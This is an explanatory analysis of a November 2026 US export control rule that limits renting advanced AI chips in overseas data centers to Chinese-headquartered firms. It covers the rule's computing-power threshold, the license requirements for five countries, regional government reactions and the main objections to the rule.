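According to Mustaffa (2026) in *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, projects that depend on Chinese demand are most at risk, and investors and lenders have begun to reassess them. Nvidia has also told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments, Yicai Global reports in *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*.

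By December 1, Johari was openly frustrated. He told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the American rules without proper records of who was buying the chips, and he asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Washington had asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. If Malaysia still lacks proper records of the buyers, its customs data will be much less useful for estimating how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought.

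Singapore was more concerned about its reputation. A government spokesperson said it did not "condone" companies using their ties to Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Two ministries said they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and US officials (Xinhua, 2026, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*). Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, promised to work toward "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses.

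Singapore's home affairs ministry has said that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations of suspected chip diversion despite repeated requests, according to Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*. But in these statements neither government accused the United States of economic coercion, as Beijing did. Both want to keep receiving American chips, and publicly disputing Washington's right to control them would probably not help.

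## Can Chinese firms still rent the chips abroad, and what did the November 2026 rule change?

Chinese companies can still rent advanced AI chips abroad. But since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a license to supply a foreign data center if they know it will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 Nvidia B200 chips per data center. Data centers that were already renting out more than that have until about February 17, 2027 to get a license.

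### Why renting was not an export

A Chinese engineer who rents servers in Malaysia logs in from Beijing, uploads data and code, trains a model and downloads the result. The servers stay in Malaysia in their owner's possession. The EAR control the movement of goods, software and technology, so BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to them. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software that a company hosts for foreign users, as long as they can't download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology.

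The May 2026 guidance did not stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad, because the headquarters test depends on who receives the chips. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent passed the test even if all of its customers were in Beijing.

A few controls addressed remote use before November. BIS's May 2025 policy statement on AI training required a license if the seller knew that a cloud company would train models for weapons or military intelligence. The Federal Register rule of January 2026 on H200 sales required Chinese buyers to screen their customers to "prevent unauthorized remote access". But neither would have stopped an ordinary Chinese internet company from renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia to train a commercial model.

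Some members of Congress wanted to give BIS direct power over such rentals. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The law firm says the House passed the bill partly because many people believed there was a gap in BIS's legal authority.

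In November, BIS used its existing authority to require a license for the chips that a data center will rent out, not for the rental itself. Wiley Rein therefore says the rule narrows the 2009 position but does not, on its face, completely overturn it.

### Why BIS acted in November

BIS's press release about the rule is dated November 15, another Sunday, and BIS filed the rule for public inspection the next day. In the release, BIS says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the White House. That is an odd thing for an agency to say about its own regulation, and BIS doesn't explain why other parts of the government wrote an export control. Commerce may have lost the internal argument over chip policy that Hawkins described in June, but no official seems to have confirmed this.

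The rule also came during a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that he had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Information alleged in a headline that the two had long-standing ties that "enabled" more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's reference to an "alleged espionage scandal" involving Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department's criminal investigation was still open in November.

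Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That is probably right about the timing, but officials had been considering remote access controls for much longer. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, published shortly before the rule, said that issuing the rule could help Commerce push back against its critics. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of intense congressional oversight.

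Representative Moolenaar, who had pressed BIS over foundries in August, welcomed the rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said it showed the United States was serious about closing loopholes China had used "for years".

The rule refers to "super intelligence" (SI) chips, which are the same chips BIS used to call AI chips. BIS changed its wording because an executive order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

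### How much is 12 million TPP?

The main control, in the new § 744.24 of the EAR, requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced computing items if the seller has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS counts anything over 12,000,000 TPP as significant. The control covers ".a" and ".b" items, along with related ".z" products, software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

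The table converts the limit into chips by dividing it by the TPP of each model.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 330 |
| AMD MI350X | About 37,000 | About 320 |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 140,000 | About 85 |

This limit is low by industry standards. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, 330 Blackwell chips would cost about $15 million and use about 0.6 megawatts. In May 2025, BIS had told sellers to give extra scrutiny to data centers with at least 10 megawatts of servers, about 17 times as much. The Indonesian data center that INF Tech rents from has 2,300 Blackwell chips, about seven times the new limit. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 racks in July 2025, which is at least 60 times the limit.

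The limit will also allow fewer chips each year as chips become more powerful. A data center could stay under it with 700 H100s but not with 100 Rubins.

TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, not how long a customer uses them. On a plain reading, a Chinese company could rent 300 B200s all year without taking the data center over the limit, but renting 400 for a weekend would exceed it.

Morrison Foerster says the limit applies to the total computing power that a data center provides to Chinese-headquartered customers. By that reading, four unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 B200s each would put their provider over the limit. Wiley Rein's summary refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which could suggest a separate limit for each customer. The reference to an "aggregate" TPP supports Morrison Foerster's reading, and a cautious provider would count all its Chinese customers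 together.

BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products an online store displays or which videos a social media app plays next. It says these don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be valuable to companies like ByteDance and Alibaba, which run such systems on a huge scale. Compliance is likely to be hard to check, because the same chips can also train language models, and a cloud provider may not know exactly what its customers are running.

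When a license is required, BIS is more likely to let a company like Alibaba rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia than buy them there. It will review rental applications under § 744.24 case by case, but it applies a presumption of denial to ".a" data-center chips going to Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China and Macau.

### Linked data centers and middlemen

BIS adds "linked data centers" together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by dividing its servers among them. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. They can be far apart, because a digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count the sites together, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

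Data centers with no such links apparently have separate limits. A Chinese company might rent 330 B200s from each of ten unconnected providers and get 3,300 chips without any provider exceeding the limit. This would be a poor way to train a large model, since the chips must exchange data constantly during training. It would work much better for running a finished model, because different data centers can serve different users. BIS says it wants to prevent both uses, but the limit seems likely to hinder training more than running finished models.

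The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so it also applies when a Chinese firm rents through a middleman. If a Malaysian data center rents servers to a cloud company in Singapore, which rents them to a customer in Shenzhen, the computing power still counts. BIS expects data centers and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

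The requirement depends on what the seller knows at the time of sale. A server maker that properly investigated its customer but was deceived would therefore have a defense under § 744.24 that it lacked under the version of the headquarters test BIS relied on in May. But a seller that avoids asking about a data center's customers can still be liable.

BIS also bars companies from using the EAR's *de minimis* rule when someone in the supply chain knows that the chips are going to a restricted data center, according to Morrison Foerster. That rule can otherwise exempt a foreign-made product, such as a server, from US controls if it contains only a small share of controlled American parts.

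### When a data center changes its customers

The license requirement can apply years after delivery. For example, suppliers would not need a license to sell 2,000 B200s to a Canadian-owned data center in Toronto that serves Canadian banks. But if one of the banks left two years later and the data center offered 500 of the chips to a Chinese games company, the data center would need a license before renting them out, even though no one would be shipping anything.

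BIS can require this because a change of use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the chips stay in the same place. The duty falls on the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, even if that company took no part in the original purchase. BIS's description of the provision doesn't limit it to chips delivered after November 19, so it appears to cover older chips too.

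The control doesn't seem to cover data centers in the United States. BIS describes it as applying to "overseas data centers", and delivering a server to Virginia is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent more than 330 B200s in Virginia without triggering § 744.24, though the provider would still have to consider the controls on weapons and military intelligence. The difference makes some sense, because American authorities can inspect a data center and demand its records much more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia.

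### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

The rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it, although some reports, including Inquisitr's, said it would take effect in 90 days. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Some shipments already on their way have a conditional 30-day grace period.

Data centers that were providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese-headquartered companies before the rule was published must get a license within 90 days to continue, "or face future export restrictions". This wording requires them to have the license by then, not just to have applied, so whether a data center avoids restrictions may depend on how fast BIS works. In July, Senator Warren cited reports that BIS was failing to issue licenses on time. The deadline comes only four weeks after comments close,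 which leaves BIS little time to change the terms first.

BIS would normally call continuing without a license a violation and fine the company. Here it threatens "future export restrictions" instead, probably because a data center that already has its chips and its Chinese customers isn't exporting anything or changing how it uses the chips, so there may be no new transaction to license. But BIS can make it hard for the owner to buy more chips, for instance by putting the company on the Entity List, as the government did with Megaspeed four days after the rule took effect. A data center that can't replace or upgrade its chips would gradually lose its business, so the threat is serious even if BIS never imposes a fine.

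The rule raises the question of whether these data centers had been operating legally. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Operators have a strong answer to any claim that renting itself was illegal, because BIS had said since 2009 that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR, and it did not mention renting in the May 2026 guidance.

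BIS would have a better case against a data center built for a single Chinese customer. The headquarters test covers chips destined for a Chinese-headquartered company, and BIS could argue that the customer was the real recipient even though another company held title to the chips. Megaspeed's dealings with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex show what such a case might look like, since Apex appears to have deposited roughly the full price of some of the hardware. But the same facts fit an ordinary rental with a large deposit. If BIS treated every big rental as a disguised purchase, it would struggle to explain why it needed a new rule.

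### Five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data center has any Chinese customers. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Chips sent to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 already needed licenses before the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS formally restored those requirements.

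Buyers in the five countries are exempt if they or their ultimate parent are headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. BIS describes the exemption as applying only to the country requirement. A seller can ship chips to an American cloud company in Malaysia without a license unless the seller knows that the company will rent more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to Chinese customers.

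The table shows how the rules now apply to ".a" data-center chips, assuming the seller knows who the customers are and can't use a license exception.

| Data center | Chinese customers | Was BIS enforcing a license requirement just before November 19? | License needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | None | No | Yes |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | None | No | No, if the seller reports |
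| American-owned, in Malaysia | Renting 500 B200s | No | Yes |
| Canadian-owned, in Canada | Renting 100 B200s | No | No |
| Canadian-owned, in Canada | Renting 500 B200s | No | Yes |
| Chinese-owned, in Canada | Any or none | Yes | Yes |

The rental control applies to customers headquartered in arms-embargoed countries, and the data center can be in Canada, Japan or any other foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes the control as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries. Data centers in China already needed a license for the chips.

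The two requirements overlap in Southeast Asia, but the rental control targets data centers that openly serve Chinese customers. The country requirement lets BIS examine a buyer before it gets any chips, which is more useful against a company that lies about its customers or plans to smuggle the hardware. If the requirement had existed in July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a license for its racks even if Megaspeed was Singaporean-owned and had no Chinese customers.

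### What became of the headquarters test and the May guidance

The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and its control on the weights of advanced AI models. Most sellers noticed little difference, since BIS had not been enforcing those parts. But BIS had based the headquarters test for ".a" chips in its May 2026 guidance on the worldwide requirement.

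The headquarters test still applies after the rescission. BIS writes that "at present" sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. For example, a seller can't ship Blackwell servers to a Chinese company's Canadian subsidiary without a license. BIS calls the rental control "a logical extension" of this requirement.

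Much of the May guidance is therefore obsolete, because BIS issued it to explain which parts of the worldwide requirement it was enforcing, and that requirement no longer exists. The guidance still matters for sales made before November 19, since it is BIS's clearest statement of why sellers needed a license during the disputed year.

It is less clear whether the guidance's allowance for data centers that already had the chips still applies, because BIS doesn't mention it in its summary of the November rule. A small data center that received a few unlicensed servers can probably still rely on the allowance.

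A Chinese company's overseas subsidiary probably can't run a large data center for its parent for long without a license. The 90-day deadline covers any data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with a Chinese parent, whoever owns it. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary bought 1,000 B200s during the disputed year and runs them for its parent, its data center appears to need a license. BIS would then have to decide whether to license the continued use of chips that it believes should not have been sold to the subsidiary without permission.

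BIS also kept the worldwide reach that the AI Diffusion Rule had given the foreign direct product rule. Without that reach, a server built in Taiwan for a Malaysian-owned data center could have been outside the EAR, in which case BIS could not have required a license based on who would rent it. The Trump administration's control on renting therefore depends on part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued and Trump officials promised to scrap.

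### Objections

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the rule's compliance costs, its choice of countries, and BIS's ability to enforce it. BIS doesn't appear to have replied to such objections yet. It would normally do so after the comment period, but the rule already partly addresses some of them.

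In the five countries, the rule is hardest on local companies that have no Chinese customers. A Malaysian bank that wants its own AI servers needs a license, while an American bank in Malaysia doesn't. Local cloud companies face the same disadvantage against American competitors, who can promise customers new chips without waiting for BIS. One security argument for the difference is that American courts can reach an American parent company's assets and executives. But the exemption also favors American cloud companies, and governments in the region could reasonably see it as protectionism.

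In May 2025, the administration complained that the AI Diffusion Rule downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". BIS has now done something similar to five of them, and it lists "downgrading the country's status" as a possible consequence for governments that tolerate evasion. The new rule is still much narrower than the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited computing power in India, Poland and Switzerland. Non-Chinese buyers in those countries now generally need no license unless they serve large Chinese customers.

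The choice of countries is easier to defend for Southeast Asia than for Brazil. Public reports of suspected smuggling and large Chinese rentals mostly concern Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. BIS's summary gives no evidence about individual countries, so it is unclear why Brazil is on the list and other countries with growing data center industries aren't. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which partly addresses the concern that smugglers will move to countries not on the list. But BIS would usually have to notice the move first, and chips could leave in the meantime.

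Enforcement is the most serious of these problems. BIS can learn from shipping records where a server went, but not who is logged in to it, so it will have to rely largely on what data centers find out about their customers and choose to report. A Chinese company that can set up a false buyer can also set up a false cloud customer, probably more cheaply, since the customer needs no warehouse or data center of its own.

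BIS may not need to watch every data center, however, because a few suppliers control most of the chips. After the rule appeared, Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, which went further than the rule required. If suppliers would rather lose some sales than risk a violation, they will do much of the enforcement themselves. But honest customers may also go without chips, and what the rule restricts in practice will depend partly on how cautious Nvidia decides to be.
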